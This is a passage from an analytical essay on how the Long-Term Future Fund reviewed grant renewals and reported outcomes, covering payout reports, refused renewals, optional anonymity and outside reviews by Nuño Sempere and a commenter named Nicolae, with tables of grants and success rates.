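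| Tegan McCaslin, AI forecasting research | $80,401 | Two | One finished report and a draft of another |
| David Manheim, research on the structure of AI risk | $80,000 | One | General knowledge of Manheim's work and that of several team members |
| Anonymous doctoral student | $41,869 | One | Publication record |
| Alexander Turner, research on avoiding side effects | $30,000 | Two | Very little new, after two detailed evaluations and good references |

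The survey for AI Safety Camp was the most thorough of these checks. In April 2019 Habryka had written that he would want to engage with the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal. When he next recommended a renewal, he was more uncertain about it than about any of his other recommendations in that round, mainly because he had seen little evidence of how the last two camps went. He did the survey only before the 2021 grant, when the LTFF was already the camp's most central and reliable funder.

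Some alumni told Habryka that they had benefited greatly. None reported substantial harm, and all thought the camp had been at worst slightly less valuable than what they would have done instead. Habryka also sought out alumni who had since done promising work, which may have made the results look better. His main worry, that participants got too little mentoring, remained. He recommended the grant partly because he now believed that newcomers needed more events of this kind than he had previously thought.

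A new evaluator, guest manager Daniel Eth, wrote the case for McCaslin's renewal; Habryka had written the case for an earlier grant. Eth had already read one of her reports and skimmed a draft of the other. He thought her questions were important and neglected, her methods were mostly reasonable and her data was thin. He also questioned whether a third grant for independent research was good for her, since people who work alone get little feedback and their work can go unnoticed. He still supported the grant, and advised her to publish more of her unfinished work.

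Manheim's case was weaker on this point. Habryka quoted his own 2019 reasons for trusting Manheim's judgement and added that he had received no evidence against them since. This is reassuring only to the extent that bad news was likely to reach him, and it may not have been if nobody was looking for it. He said more about the project, which he found high-level and vague, and about the team, several of whose members he thought promising.

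Turner's renewal involved the least new work, but it is easier to defend. Habryka had studied the two previous applications closely, followed the research in between, and heard from other researchers who found it valuable. He was sceptical of the whole approach at first, but Turner's work made him more open to it. If that left him 90% confident, then going by the earlier table, another check would probably have been a waste of time.

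Gleave made a testable prediction about the anonymous student. The student had published in leading venues, including a joint first-author paper in *Science*, but none of the work was directly about the long-term future. Gleave saw about a 25% chance that the student would fail to move to more relevant topics within three years, and said he would regret the grant in that case. Gleave had left the fund by the time the three years ended in 2024.

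Some earlier renewals had even less to do with results. In April 2019, the fund supported Ought, a nonprofit that tries to apply ideas from AI safety in practice, for the second time. The managers gave largely the same reasons as in the previous round and added that they wanted to help Ought depend less on its two main funders. They didn't discuss what the first grant had achieved, although only a few months had passed. In the same round, Habryka recommended money for a person who had organised a small conference with an earlier grant. The testimonials were positive, but he hadn't had time to look at the reviews of that person's work in detail.

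The fund promised to evaluate grants in detail when grantees reapplied, but it did so only some of the time. Managers usually had an opinion about what the grantee had done, and a few collected evidence, but the amount of checking varied widely.

### Renewals the fund refused

The LTFF seems never to have published a renewal rate. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported an overall acceptance rate of 37.4%, or 50.0% excluding applications that the fund rejected without a full evaluation. Neither figure separates new applicants from returning ones. Payout reports list only the grants a fund made, so readers can count repeat grantees but not the past grantees who applied again and were rejected.

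A renewal rate would be hard to interpret. If the fund had renewed 80% of the grantees who asked, it might have been too lenient, or grantees whose projects had failed might not have asked because they expected a refusal. It would help to know how many requests the fund refused because of poor results.

AI Safety Camp is also the clearest public case of a refusal. In a comment on the organisers' later appeal for donations, Habryka explained why he had recommended against funding a camp planned for around 2023. The new format relied more on research leads, who each propose a project and run a team, so he evaluated the leads and their teams directly. He was unexcited by almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

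He still felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he thought the quality of the leads had fallen so much that those camps were no longer a good guide to the new one. So although the refusal ended a series of grants, it was based on a forecast about a changed programme, much like a decision on a first application, rather than on poor results.

The camp's supporters put more weight on its record. In the appeal, AI Safety Camp cited a preliminary result from an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, which estimated one new AI safety researcher for roughly every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. A former participant who had gone on to work at the AI safety organisation Apollo commented that they thought four of the six people on their team had attended a camp. They had also looked briefly at the new projects and found them no worse on average than those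 of two years earlier, which Habryka would have disputed.

The disagreement is mainly about how much a good record should count once the programme has changed. Habryka's approach seems reasonable if research leads matter as much as he thought. But the organisers told other critics that most of the camp's value came from what participants learned and did afterwards. If so, a weak project could still start a good career, and the alumni are better evidence than the project list.

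Managers sometimes set a higher bar for the next grant in advance. In one April 2019 report, Habryka wrote that he was unlikely to recommend another six months of funding for the grantee without a relatively exciting new research project. If that person never reapplied, the warning may have saved everybody time, but a count of refused renewals would miss the case.

### Stopping by doing nothing

Most LTFF stipends ran for a fixed term, so the fund could end its support by letting the term run out, which is easier than dismissing an employee. Gleave pointed out in 2020 that employers avoid risky hires partly because dismissals damage morale and trial periods take a lot of supervision. A fund can support a risky candidate for a while, and the work they produce makes it easier for an employer to judge them.

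This also means the LTFF could stop funding unsuccessful work without identifying it as unsuccessful. A researcher who has achieved nothing may not reapply, and the money goes to somebody else. The fund loses only one grant on that researcher, but it may go on to fund five similar people who fail for the same reason.

Once a grantee reapplies, the grantmaker has to decide to stop funding them, which is harder if the grantee has given up a job and has no other income. In 2020 one commenter worried that if the LTFF rarely renewed its grants, independent researchers would go back to more secure work in universities and established organisations. A refusal can also close a small organisation permanently. The organisers of AI Safety Camp wrote that losing their funding probably meant the end of the programme, because it is hard to restart one after the staff have moved on. A manager with only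 tentative doubts about a project may reasonably hesitate to end it this way.

The managers and grantees also often knew each other. Gooen, for example, received a grant in 2019 to build forecasting software and was a guest manager two years later. When the fund considered paying for two engineers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, Gleave took no part in the final discussion or the vote, but his colleagues had already asked for his opinion of the engineers' work. He was probably the best person to ask, and in such a small field it is hard to find a reviewer who understands the work but doesn't know the people.

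Sunk cost could add to this. A manager who has supported somebody for two years may see a third grant as a way to make the first two worthwhile, even though that money is gone either way. None of the published reports gives this as a reason, but people would seldom admit to it.

Even mild leniency can remove much of a check's value. In the $40,000 example, suppose the reviewer likes the researcher and so approves 95% of good projects but catches only 30% of bad ones. The average gain falls from $16,000 to $11,600. The check is still better than renewing blindly, but it has lost more than half its value.

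Grantmakers also have a principled reason to demand less of some grantees. In the May 2021 report, Evan Hubinger explained a $35,000 grant to the independent researcher John Wentworth by arguing that people who have shown they can do good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to follow ideas that others don't find exciting. A researcher who has to produce something impressive every six months will probably avoid hard problems. But the argument applies only after somebody has judged the earlier work to be good. Hubinger had read and liked a good deal of Wentworth's work, and two other researchers in the same area agreed with him.

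Since the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed, different people may decide whether its former grantees get more money. According to the fund's closing announcement, EA Funds has moved almost all LTFF applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission. Several evaluators rank the projects there, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely. A grantee's earlier supporter can still argue for funding them but can no longer decide alone. Grantees can also apply to the Transformative AI Fund, whose new managers have no earlier recommendations of their own to defend.

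## What the Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports record

A funder considering a former LTFF grantee may want to know why the LTFF backed that person and what it hoped to get for the money. The payout reports are usually the only public source. In 2019 they explained every grant, but by 2023 most grants got only a line in a table.

### An entry from April 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2019* (2019) gives reasons for all 21 grants in a round worth $875,150. The fund manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote its entry, and the length depended on how much time that manager had. Helen Toner explained a $17,900 grant for a careers workshop in two sentences. Habryka wrote at length about most of his recommendations. He thought funders gave too little feedback, so he tried to give his real reasons even when others would have been easier to defend.

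One of his entries explains a $30,000 grant to Alexander Turner, then a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching. It begins with extracts from Turner's application. Turner wanted to spend a term or more on safety research instead of teaching. He had already designed a method for limiting how much an AI system changes its surroundings during a task, and he planned to produce publishable work for his thesis.

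Habryka's reasons were mostly about how Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them publicly on LessWrong. He had started on open problems before finishing the usual background reading, and he asked for criticism early. Habryka wanted many more people to enter the field this way.

He thought work on measuring an AI system's side effects was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. But other researchers he trusted were excited about it. He wrote that if they hadn't supported it, he would probably have refused the grant or recommended a smaller one.

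The entry is frank and detailed, but it's hard to use for evaluation because Habryka didn't say what would count as success, how likely he thought it was, or when somebody should check. Suppose that by 2021 Turner had published two papers that hardly anyone used, while three other students had copied his way of entering the field. Evaluators could quote the entry to support calling the grant a success because of the example Turner set, or a disappointment because of the research, even though Habryka had expected the research to turn out this way.

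A few more sentences would have fixed most of this. Habryka could have written, to use invented numbers, that he saw a 60% chance of a peer-reviewed paper within eighteen months and a 20% chance that researchers outside Turner's circle would build on it, and that he would check both in October 2020. Managers seldom wrote such forecasts, though Gleave made one in 2021 about an anonymous doctoral student.

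Some other entries in the April report included the applicants' own measures of success. Ozzie Gooen, who was building forecasting software, planned to track user activity and votes on his LessWrong posts, and AI Safety Camp sent its participants questionnaires and counted their articles. The Long-Term Future Fund published these plans without saying what results it would consider satisfactory.

Habryka was more specific about Metaculus, a forecasting website that asked for $150,000 and got $70,000. He expected it to struggle without someone working on it full-time, and he hoped the grant would help it hire someone. If it found a good candidate, he could imagine recommending the full amount. Anyone could check later whether Metaculus had made the hire.

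In the entries for three independent researchers who got $30,000 each, another manager, Alex Zhu, wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, would assess the quality of their work. Zhu set no date or standard for this. MIRI was a slightly awkward choice, since one of its researchers had recommended one of the three, and MIRI received $50,000 in the same round. The fund doesn't appear to have published MIRI's assessments.

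Habryka's doubts about Turner proved useful to later readers. He returned to them in the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), when the fund approved another $220,000 for Turner. He still wasn't excited about Turner's choice of research directions, but he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner had got more insight than Habryka expected from an approach Habryka had thought fruitless.

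The two entries show that Habryka changed his mind about something specific, though he lacked the space to explain why in any depth. He also wrote that only the 2019 grant had a public write-up, apparently forgetting the one he had written for the May 2021 report.

### How the reports got shorter

In November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund made 15 grants totaling $471,000 and explained most of them in a paragraph or two. Habryka said the explanations were short because of a busy period of restructuring and fundraising, and that he planned to publish fuller ones within a few weeks.

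Even short entries could include news of earlier grants. In April, Habryka wrote that if Tegan McCaslin asked for more money for her own research, he would want to spend much more time reading her work and talking with her. In November he recommended another $40,000, citing testimonials and some promising drafts on two subjects. The entry doesn't show whether he did all the reading he had planned.

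The fund also gave a second grant to Roam Research, which makes note-taking software, and announced that it didn't plan a third. One of the managers explained in the comments that they had expected Roam to attract investors, and it had just done so, partly because the fund's money had given it enough time. The fund stopped paying because the project had done well. This is one of the clearest results in the LTFF's public record, but the report itself doesn't mention it.

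The May 2021 report had long entries again. The Long-Term Future Fund shortened them in its December 2021 report because the managers had more grants to make and little time. It gave reasons for about 20 of the 34 grants and listed only a name, a sum and a line about the purpose for the rest. Bergal planned to write one-sentence summaries of most future grants, with more on the larger or more interesting ones.

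Short summaries make it hard to tell whether the fund learned what it set out to learn. In the December 2021 report, Evan Hubinger explained a $305,000 grant to the PIBBSS Fellowship, a summer programme that pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. He worried that the fellows wouldn't stay in the field, and one reason for the grant was to find out how many would. The fund gave PIBBSS another $180,200 in June 2022 and $103,822 in March 2024. It should have had at least a first answer by 2024, but the public record of each later grant is a single table entry that doesn't mention the question.

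Bergal then stopped requiring write-ups, and the fund listed its public grants in an online database instead. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she wrote that she had hoped individual managers would still publish their reasons, but that in hindsight they obviously wouldn't without her active encouragement. The next payout report covered sixteen months of grants.

The table shows that the fund published reasons for few of its grants after 2021. The last column counts entries that mention a result of the same grant. Some of these counts are approximate because a few entries are borderline.

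| Period | Grants | Amount | Grants with reasons | Entries with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | 21 | $875,150 | 21 | 0 |
| November 2019 round | 15 | $471,000 | 15 | 0 |
| Second half of 2021 | 34 | $2.08 million | About 20 | 1 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | 15 | About 6 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | 7 | 5 |

Three of the 15 entries for 2022 to 2023 cover grants the fund had approved but not yet paid. For most other grants in the last two periods, readers have a name, a sum, a date and a purpose. According to Zhang and colleagues, the purpose is usually the applicant's short description from the application form. It describes what the applicant planned to do, but not what the manager expected or what happened.

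### Results in the later reports

The fund published its 2019 reports too soon after the grants for there to be results. The report for 2022 and early 2023 came out in August 2023, when its oldest grants were about nineteen months old. The delay disappointed readers, but it let the managers report how some of the grants had turned out. The only result in the December 2021 report also comes from a project that finished before publication, a $27,000 study of which islands could feed themselves if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked out the sun.

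The most useful entry in the report by Bergal and colleagues is about Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. In early 2022, the fund gave the site's three founders $200,000 for four months of work. The entry includes Linchuan Zhang's notes from March 2022 and an addendum from June 2023. In the notes, Zhang described the grant as a bet on three strong engineers and their ability to work as a team, rather than on play-money markets.

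Fifteen months later, Zhang thought the team was doing as well as expected or somewhat better, and that many people found the website useful or at least interesting. But Zhang was less sure of the grant's overall value, because funding had become much scarcer and $200,000 could have bought more elsewhere than it seemed when the grant was made. Since Zhang described both the team's progress and the change in funding, a reader can see that the doubts were about the price rather than Manifold's work.

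Zhang also judged the decision to make a grant separately from its result. One grant paid Solomon Sia $71,000 to study how the United States could better regulate prediction markets. Zhang still thought it had been a good grant given the information available at the time, but was unsure how happy to be with it in hindsight.

The fund seems to have learned of another result almost by accident. Caleb Parikh wrote that he hadn't yet reviewed how a $72,827 workshop in Japan, run by the AI safety company Conjecture, had gone. According to a short update, Conjecture had sent him its own account of the workshop and told him that some Japanese participants were thinking of starting a safety organisation. The fund's practice was to show grantees their entries before publication, so Conjecture was probably responding to a draft. Collecting news this way takes very little effort, but it relies on the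 grantee's own account, and a manager who knows that the grantee will read the entry may soften it.

In the 2024 report, Zhang and colleagues highlighted seven grants. Three of the entries have a separate paragraph on outcomes:

- Joshua Clymer had published the paper and the test he proposed. He found that models which learn to follow instructions on easy tasks don't reliably do so on hard ones.
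- Gabriel Mukobi, who got $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, had produced several publications and won places on four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. He also graduated early and didn't need all of the money.
- Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had turned their blog posts into two papers and put them online, but no conference or journal had formally published them as far as Zhang knew.

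The last of these is the most informative, because the grant had a definite aim that the grantees hadn't yet met. Mukobi's results look impressive, but they don't settle the managers' original doubt about whether paying for master's degrees is worthwhile. He already had a perfect undergraduate average and had started Stanford's AI alignment group, so he might have done nearly as well without the grant.

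Two more entries describe results in the main text. Robert Miles had released a long and popular video after about a year without new ones, and Zhang considered Miles's other projects less successful than his videos. Logan Smith's team had published a method for finding interpretable features inside language models. Zhang thought this line of work was among the most meaningful advances of 2023, but a senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed. The researcher thought similar work by the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable, because only Anthropic's evidence was strong enough for others to build on. Zhang published the objection and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it.

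The last two reports cover 468 grants and give results for about 11 (roughly 2%). The managers chose which grants to write about, and Zhang warned that the 2024 highlights were probably unrepresentative. Readers therefore can't use these results to estimate how often the fund's grants succeeded.

Donors did ask for that kind of estimate. In the comments on the 2023 report, one person asked what fraction of people funded to retrain were doing useful work several years later. A representative of the fund replied that it had no public figures, that quick internal checks looked encouraging, and that it was working on retrospective evaluations, mostly with outside groups. The representative also thought the fund had been making such grants for only a year or two. Another commenter pointed to an early example of such a grant in the April 2019 report, and the representative promised to pass it on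 to the people doing the evaluations.

### Optional public reporting

Bergal's fund also stopped requiring every grant to be made public. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked for no public report, according to Bergal and colleagues. They received $1.41 million, about 12% of the money paid. In the following eleven months, 13 grantees who received $529,819 asked for no public report, and another 25 who received $790,251 were listed anonymously. Together these 38 grantees received about a quarter of the money paid in those months. The largest grant in the 2024 table, $275,000 for a platform for studying the inner workings of language models, went to an unnamed grantee.

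In comments on the 2023 report, the fund's representatives gave several reasons for such requests. Some people don't want strangers to find their income or research through a search engine. Others don't want a public link to effective altruism, especially early in their careers, when they are unsure what they will do next. Only a small minority worried that publicity would spread dangerous information.

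If people who are unsure about their careers ask for privacy more often, the public list will contain too few of those who later left the field. This could matter a lot, because 38 of the 141 grants are hidden or anonymous. If an outsider found that 60% of the other 103 had succeeded, the rate for all 141 could be anywhere from 44% (if all 38 failed) to 71% (if all 38 succeeded).

Bergal defended both changes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. She had always found making more good grants a more convincing way for the fund to do good than adding to public knowledge. She said that optional reporting had brought in better opportunities, and that dropping the write-ups left overstretched managers more time for applications. She accepted that others might disagree, and regretted that the fund hadn't published more.

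Several people had told Bergal that they were disappointed by the lack of detailed reports. A commenter on the 2023 report said its detailed reasons made them more comfortable with what the fund was doing. The commenter found it hard to accept spending $100,000 on one person's AI safety research when their own organisation could treat more than 50,000 patients in rural Uganda for that sum.

Bergal's case for optional reporting is plausible but hard to check. She didn't say how many applicants would not have applied under the old rule, and some of those who asked for privacy would surely have accepted publicity if they had to. Zhang suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying, and by 2024 he had turned slightly against anonymous grants. If the fund had lost some of these applicants, it would have given their money to the next-best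 ones. Compulsory reporting would therefore have lost only the difference in value between the two groups, which may be small.

Bergal's case for dropping the write-ups is stronger for polished public explanations than for short notes. At an hour per grant, polished explanations would have taken about 10% of the fund's estimated working time. A manager can take ten minutes to write down a prediction and a date for checking it, which comes to less than 2%. The fund could have kept these notes private and still used them to make better grants later, which was the aim Bergal cared about more.

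### The grants Bergal called great

In the same post Bergal listed seven public grantees whose grants stood out to her as "great":

- Manifold Markets
- AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research
- Robert Miles
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project
- David Krueger, who set up a safety lab at Cambridge
- Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theory for AI safety
- MATS, the mentoring programme

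Bergal gave no criteria and no list of poor grants, partly because early readers had told her the draft made her seem negative about the fund overall, and she wanted to correct this. Her criticisms were mainly about slow answers and poor organisation, and she saw no particular reason to think grant quality had declined.

Bergal's choices of the Manifold grant and Kosoy's latest grant are less clear-cut than the list suggests, though she may still be right about both. Only two months earlier, Zhang had written of being more confused about the value of the Manifold grant. Habryka recommended Kosoy's grant largely on other people's word, because he had engaged relatively little with her central research and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him straightforwardly.

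A hits-based fund can reasonably defend itself by naming its hits, but the managers' own scores were a better starting point for deciding what to stop funding. The fund raised its bar when money became scarce at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. The managers could have compared the results of those grants with the results of the others. If the low-scoring grants had done just as well, the scores were a poor guide and the fund needed a different way to choose. The fund doesn't appear to have published such a comparison, and EA Funds didn't review the results of past grants when it announced the LTFF's closure.

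### The Transformative AI Fund's promised reports

EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund and plans to include breakdowns by cause area and grant size, a representative selection of write-ups, and some assessment of impact. Grants that need privacy will stay out of the database but still count in the totals. EA Funds has asked people to judge the new fund by these reports rather than by its launch announcement.

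A representative selection would be more useful than highlights, because readers could draw some conclusions about the other grants from it. It's less clear what EA Funds means by impact assessment. On its page for donors, EA Funds mentions a full-time team that sees thousands of applications and "tracks their outcomes". This could mean following what applicants go on to do, perhaps including the rejected ones, or just recording which applications succeed.

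As of early December 2026, EA Funds doesn't appear to have published the first report, which is due by the end of the year. Giving What We Can's donor guide, *Effective Altruism Funds*, lists the new fund but doesn't recommend it, because Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated it yet. The LTFF's managers planned to distribute most of their remaining money through Lightcone Commons, which has already published a report on what its first round funded.

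Even if the Transformative AI Fund's first report arrives on time, it will be too early to include many results. A six-month project that began in September 2026 won't finish until March 2027. The managers could still use the first report to record what they expect from each grant and when they intend to check. They could then compare the results with those expectations in reports from late 2027 onwards.

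## Outside reviews of Long-Term Future Fund grants

The LTFF's payout reports give results for too few grants to show how often the fund succeeded. In June 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere tried to estimate this from outside for two of its early rounds. He had some connection to the fund through Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the project and was a past grantee and guest manager of the fund.

### Sempere's review of the 2018 and 2019 grants

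In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 28 grants worth about $1 million from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Grantees had at least two years to produce something before the review, and the fund's managers had published fairly informative reasons for most of the grants. Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism. He consulted few other people, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much an outsider could learn.

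He set aside five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest. In these cases, people had told him things without expecting him to evaluate them later. He sorted the other 23 grants into five groups.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| About as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
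| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% | 100% |

Sempere showed the individual verdicts to some of the fund's managers, and a few told him the verdicts were at least somewhat useful. He published only two of the verdicts, mainly to protect grantees whose projects had failed.

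One review covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, for a total of about 963,000. If Miles received one such grant a year, each view cost about 8 cents, though Sempere calculated 7 cents. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the LTFF could claim only part of the credit. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap, and rated the grant more successful than expected.

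He admitted that the real test was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure. There is some anecdotal evidence that they did. In a 2024 forum discussion, one commenter said they knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos.

The other published verdict was on Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and in reasoning better. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, received $50,000. Sempere contacted him because an outsider who doesn't speak Russian would struggle to evaluate the project. Matyuhin said the grant had kept Kocherga open until 2020, when it became financially independent. He said it had since moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week, with about 100 to 120 registrations.

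Sempere rated the Kocherga grant as successful as expected, and thought the case for Kocherga's impact was about the same as three years earlier. So the grant had kept the centre open, as intended, but Sempere had learned little about how much good the centre did.

### How many of the grants succeeded

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which doesn't match his table. In the table, 11 of the 23 evaluated grants did at least as well as expected, or 48% by number and 41% by money. He didn't show his calculation, but he may have divided by all 28 grants, including the five he hadn't evaluated, which would give 39% by number and 33% by money.

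The choice of which grants to count makes a large difference:

| Grants counted | Successful, by number | Successful, by money |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 that Sempere could judge | 65% | 63% |
| Those 17 and the 6 with very little information | 48% | 41% |
| All 28, including the 5 he set aside | 39% | 33% |

The lower two rows count every grant without a verdict as a failure, which is too harsh. If all six grants with very little information had gone well, the success rate for the 23 would have been 74%. The true rate is therefore between 48% and 74% by number of grants, and between 41% and 76% by money. For all 28 grants, the range by number is 39% to 79%.

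The grants he couldn't judge were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others. They made up more than a third of the money in the table, so whether donors got good value depends heavily on what happened to those six grantees. The fund could find out much more easily than he could, because it could ask them.

It's also risky to apply these figures to the rest of the LTFF's grants. The 28 grants are about 3% of the more than 820 that the fund made. Even if the 17 with verdicts were a random sample of all its grants, a 65% success rate in so small a sample would be compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 83%. The sample wasn't random, and readers pointed out to Sempere that the fund had already changed a lot by 2021. It changed much more when applications surged in 2022.

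### What "as expected" means

When a reader asked Sempere whose expectations he meant, he replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose given in the fund managers' published reasons, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He would have preferred a common measure of value per dollar, but thought this was impractical for grants in such different fields.

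Sempere's approach is reasonable, but it favours modest plans. A researcher who sets out to solve a hard theoretical problem and gets halfway falls short of expectations, while a grantee who holds a promised weekend workshop meets them, even though half a solution might be worth far more than the workshop. In the comments, Sempere said that grants for conferences and workshops had generally delivered, probably because they came with more concrete plans.

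Another reader noticed that the grants with verdicts split almost evenly, with six doing better than expected, five as expected and six worse. The reader took this as a sign that the managers were well calibrated, meaning that their expectations were about right on average. But the managers mostly hadn't written down forecasts when they made the grants, so Sempere had to infer their expectations from their published reasons two years later, when he could already see many of the results. The even split may reflect how he read those reasons as much as the managers' judgement.

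People also disagreed about whether the success rate was good news. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk.

A success rate alone can't show which of two funds did more good. In an example with invented numbers, two funds each spend $800,000 on 20 grants of $40,000. At the first fund, ten grants succeed and each produces work worth $60,000, for a total of $600,000. At the second, only two succeed, but one produces work worth $60,000 and the other $2 million, for a total of $2.06 million. The second fund does more than three times as much good, with a success rate of 10% instead of 50%.

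Sempere argued that a funder should be pleased to see more failures only if the possible grants divide into duds, rare jackpots and safe bets, with the safe bets worth much less than an average gamble. Then a shortage of modest successes could mean that the fund was making the right kind of gamble. He thought it more realistic that a good organisation would have many small and medium successes before any large one, in which case repeated failure should make a funder less optimistic about that organisation.

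Sempere's table can't show which picture is right, because its top category has no upper limit. As one commenter pointed out, the results are consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the total value. Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was probably one of the weakest parts of the review. This is a serious gap for a hits-based fund, because the size of the best result could easily matter more than all the other verdicts combined.

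### Experience and missing outputs

Sempere's most useful finding for a fund manager was that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. He thought this suggested a model in which people pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it, and later get paid. He noted the model has trade-offs. An obvious one is that it shuts out people who can't afford to work unpaid.

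Someone who had read the private version had a similar impression. Few of the verdicts surprised them, and grantees who had already produced something valuable mostly went on to produce more. They guessed that a regular reader of the two forums could reach roughly the same conclusions from the list of grantees.

The pattern is plausible, but part of it may come from the way Sempere searched. An experienced researcher is more likely to have a website, a list of publications and colleagues who discuss their work online. If an experienced researcher and a newcomer each write a decent unpublished report, a brief search is more likely to turn up signs of the experienced researcher's report. Sempere acknowledged a related problem with his impression that researchers with well-defined plans did better. He wrote that he might be rating plans as less well defined because they had failed.

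The review also provides little evidence about career changes, which later became one of the LTFF's main types of grant. Only one of the grants Sempere evaluated paid for somebody to learn new skills. The fund doesn't appear to have said whether his finding about experience changed any of its decisions, and in later years it spent a lot of money on people new to AI safety. That may have been right, because a newcomer's stipend can be worth funding even with a lower chance of success if it starts a long career, but testing this would take a review of those stipends.

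Sempere was surprised by how many grantees had little information online, and at first he was inclined to count this against them. But after following up on some of the grants, he concluded that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. An outsider who treats an empty search as proof of failure will therefore make mistakes, though it is unclear how many of the six grants with very little information produced such work.

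### The $100,000 video game

In 2024 another outsider, Nicolae, searched for the results of a $100,000 LTFF grant to the company Lone Pine Games and found almost nothing (*Review of past grants*, EA Forum, 2024). The company was to develop and market a game explaining the stop button problem, the difficulty of designing an AI system that lets people switch it off and doesn't try to influence whether they do.

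The fund had approved the grant in July 2022. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game online except in EA Funds' database. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator called NewCity, in 2020, but had since stopped developing it and made the source code public. Nicolae also doubted that the new game would have been worth $100,000 even if finished, because Miles had already explained the problem in two popular videos in 2017.

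The manager who had been the main evaluator replied in the comments that the grant was bad in retrospect because the developer didn't seem to have done very much with it, although the developer might still publish something. The manager said they probably wouldn't make the grant again, because of the lack of good outputs and because money had become scarcer.

The manager also defended making this kind of bet. In the manager's experience, most such early-stage ventures produce nothing, and $100,000 would pay a competent software engineer's market salary for only two to five months. Even organisations that succeed overall often waste that much time. This is the usual argument for hits-based giving, and it's a good reason not to condemn a fund for one failed game.

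But the argument applies better to some failures than to others. Another commenter accepted it for career changes and for research that leads nowhere, and agreed that nobody can predict whether a video or game will become popular. But the commenter thought that whether the content gets made at all "shouldn't be a big roll of the dice". If many of the fund's creative grants produced nothing, the managers were probably bad at judging who would finish a project, and they could get better at that without being able to predict what will become popular.

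Commenters didn't settle whether the grant was a mistake at the time. One guessed that it had fallen below even the lower standard the fund applied in 2022. Another asked why it was so hard for people to admit that the decision had been wrong from the start. The short description of the grant in the public database gave outsiders little information for judging it.

Even a finished game would have been hard to evaluate. Commenters compared it with the game *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. *Universal Paperclips* attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One LTFF manager didn't know of anyone who had started technical safety work because of it, or of any policy success or important writing that built on it. Another commenter knew several people who had learned safety ideas from it, and guessed that it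 would have been worth more than $100,000 to the fund. Since people this close to the field disagreed so much about a famous game, a retrospective review of an obscure one would probably depend heavily on who wrote it.

Nicolae claimed to have found numerous other cases, many of them worse. These included video makers and other digital creators who had produced barely any content, people who needed a lot of money to change careers, and independent researchers who hadn't published a paper. Nicolae chose Lone Pine Games as the example because it was a company rather than an individual, which seems considerate, but didn't name or count the other cases.

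Several commenters suspected cherry-picking, and one asked for an analysis of a fair sample. The fund made 327 grants in the sixteen months around this one. If 5% of them had produced nothing, that would be about 16 grants, and anyone could find a striking one by browsing the database for an hour or two. The video game is therefore good evidence that the fund sometimes paid for nothing, but very little evidence of how often this happened. A full list of Nicolae's cases would have been more informative, though Sempere's experience suggests that some of those grantees had produced work that Nicolae couldn't find.

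An EA Funds manager offered to check such a list against the fund's internal progress reports. This would have been an easy way to find out how often an outsider's search gives the wrong answer, but nobody appears to have published a comparison.

The same manager was no longer excited about speculative advocacy grants like this one, partly because progress reports on them had rarely shown good results. The manager also thought that there were now much more cost-effective opportunities. The fund had made few such grants, so the evidence was thin, but this is still one of the clearest public signs that follow-up changed which types of grant LTFF managers favored.

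### Giving What We Can's evaluation of the fund

Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, evaluated the LTFF as a whole in 2023 to decide whether to recommend it to donors. It therefore mainly had to judge how the fund would use additional donations, rather than what came of earlier grants.

In Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the research team recommended the LTFF and planned to give it half the budget of a new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. The team gave these reasons:

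- The LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them.
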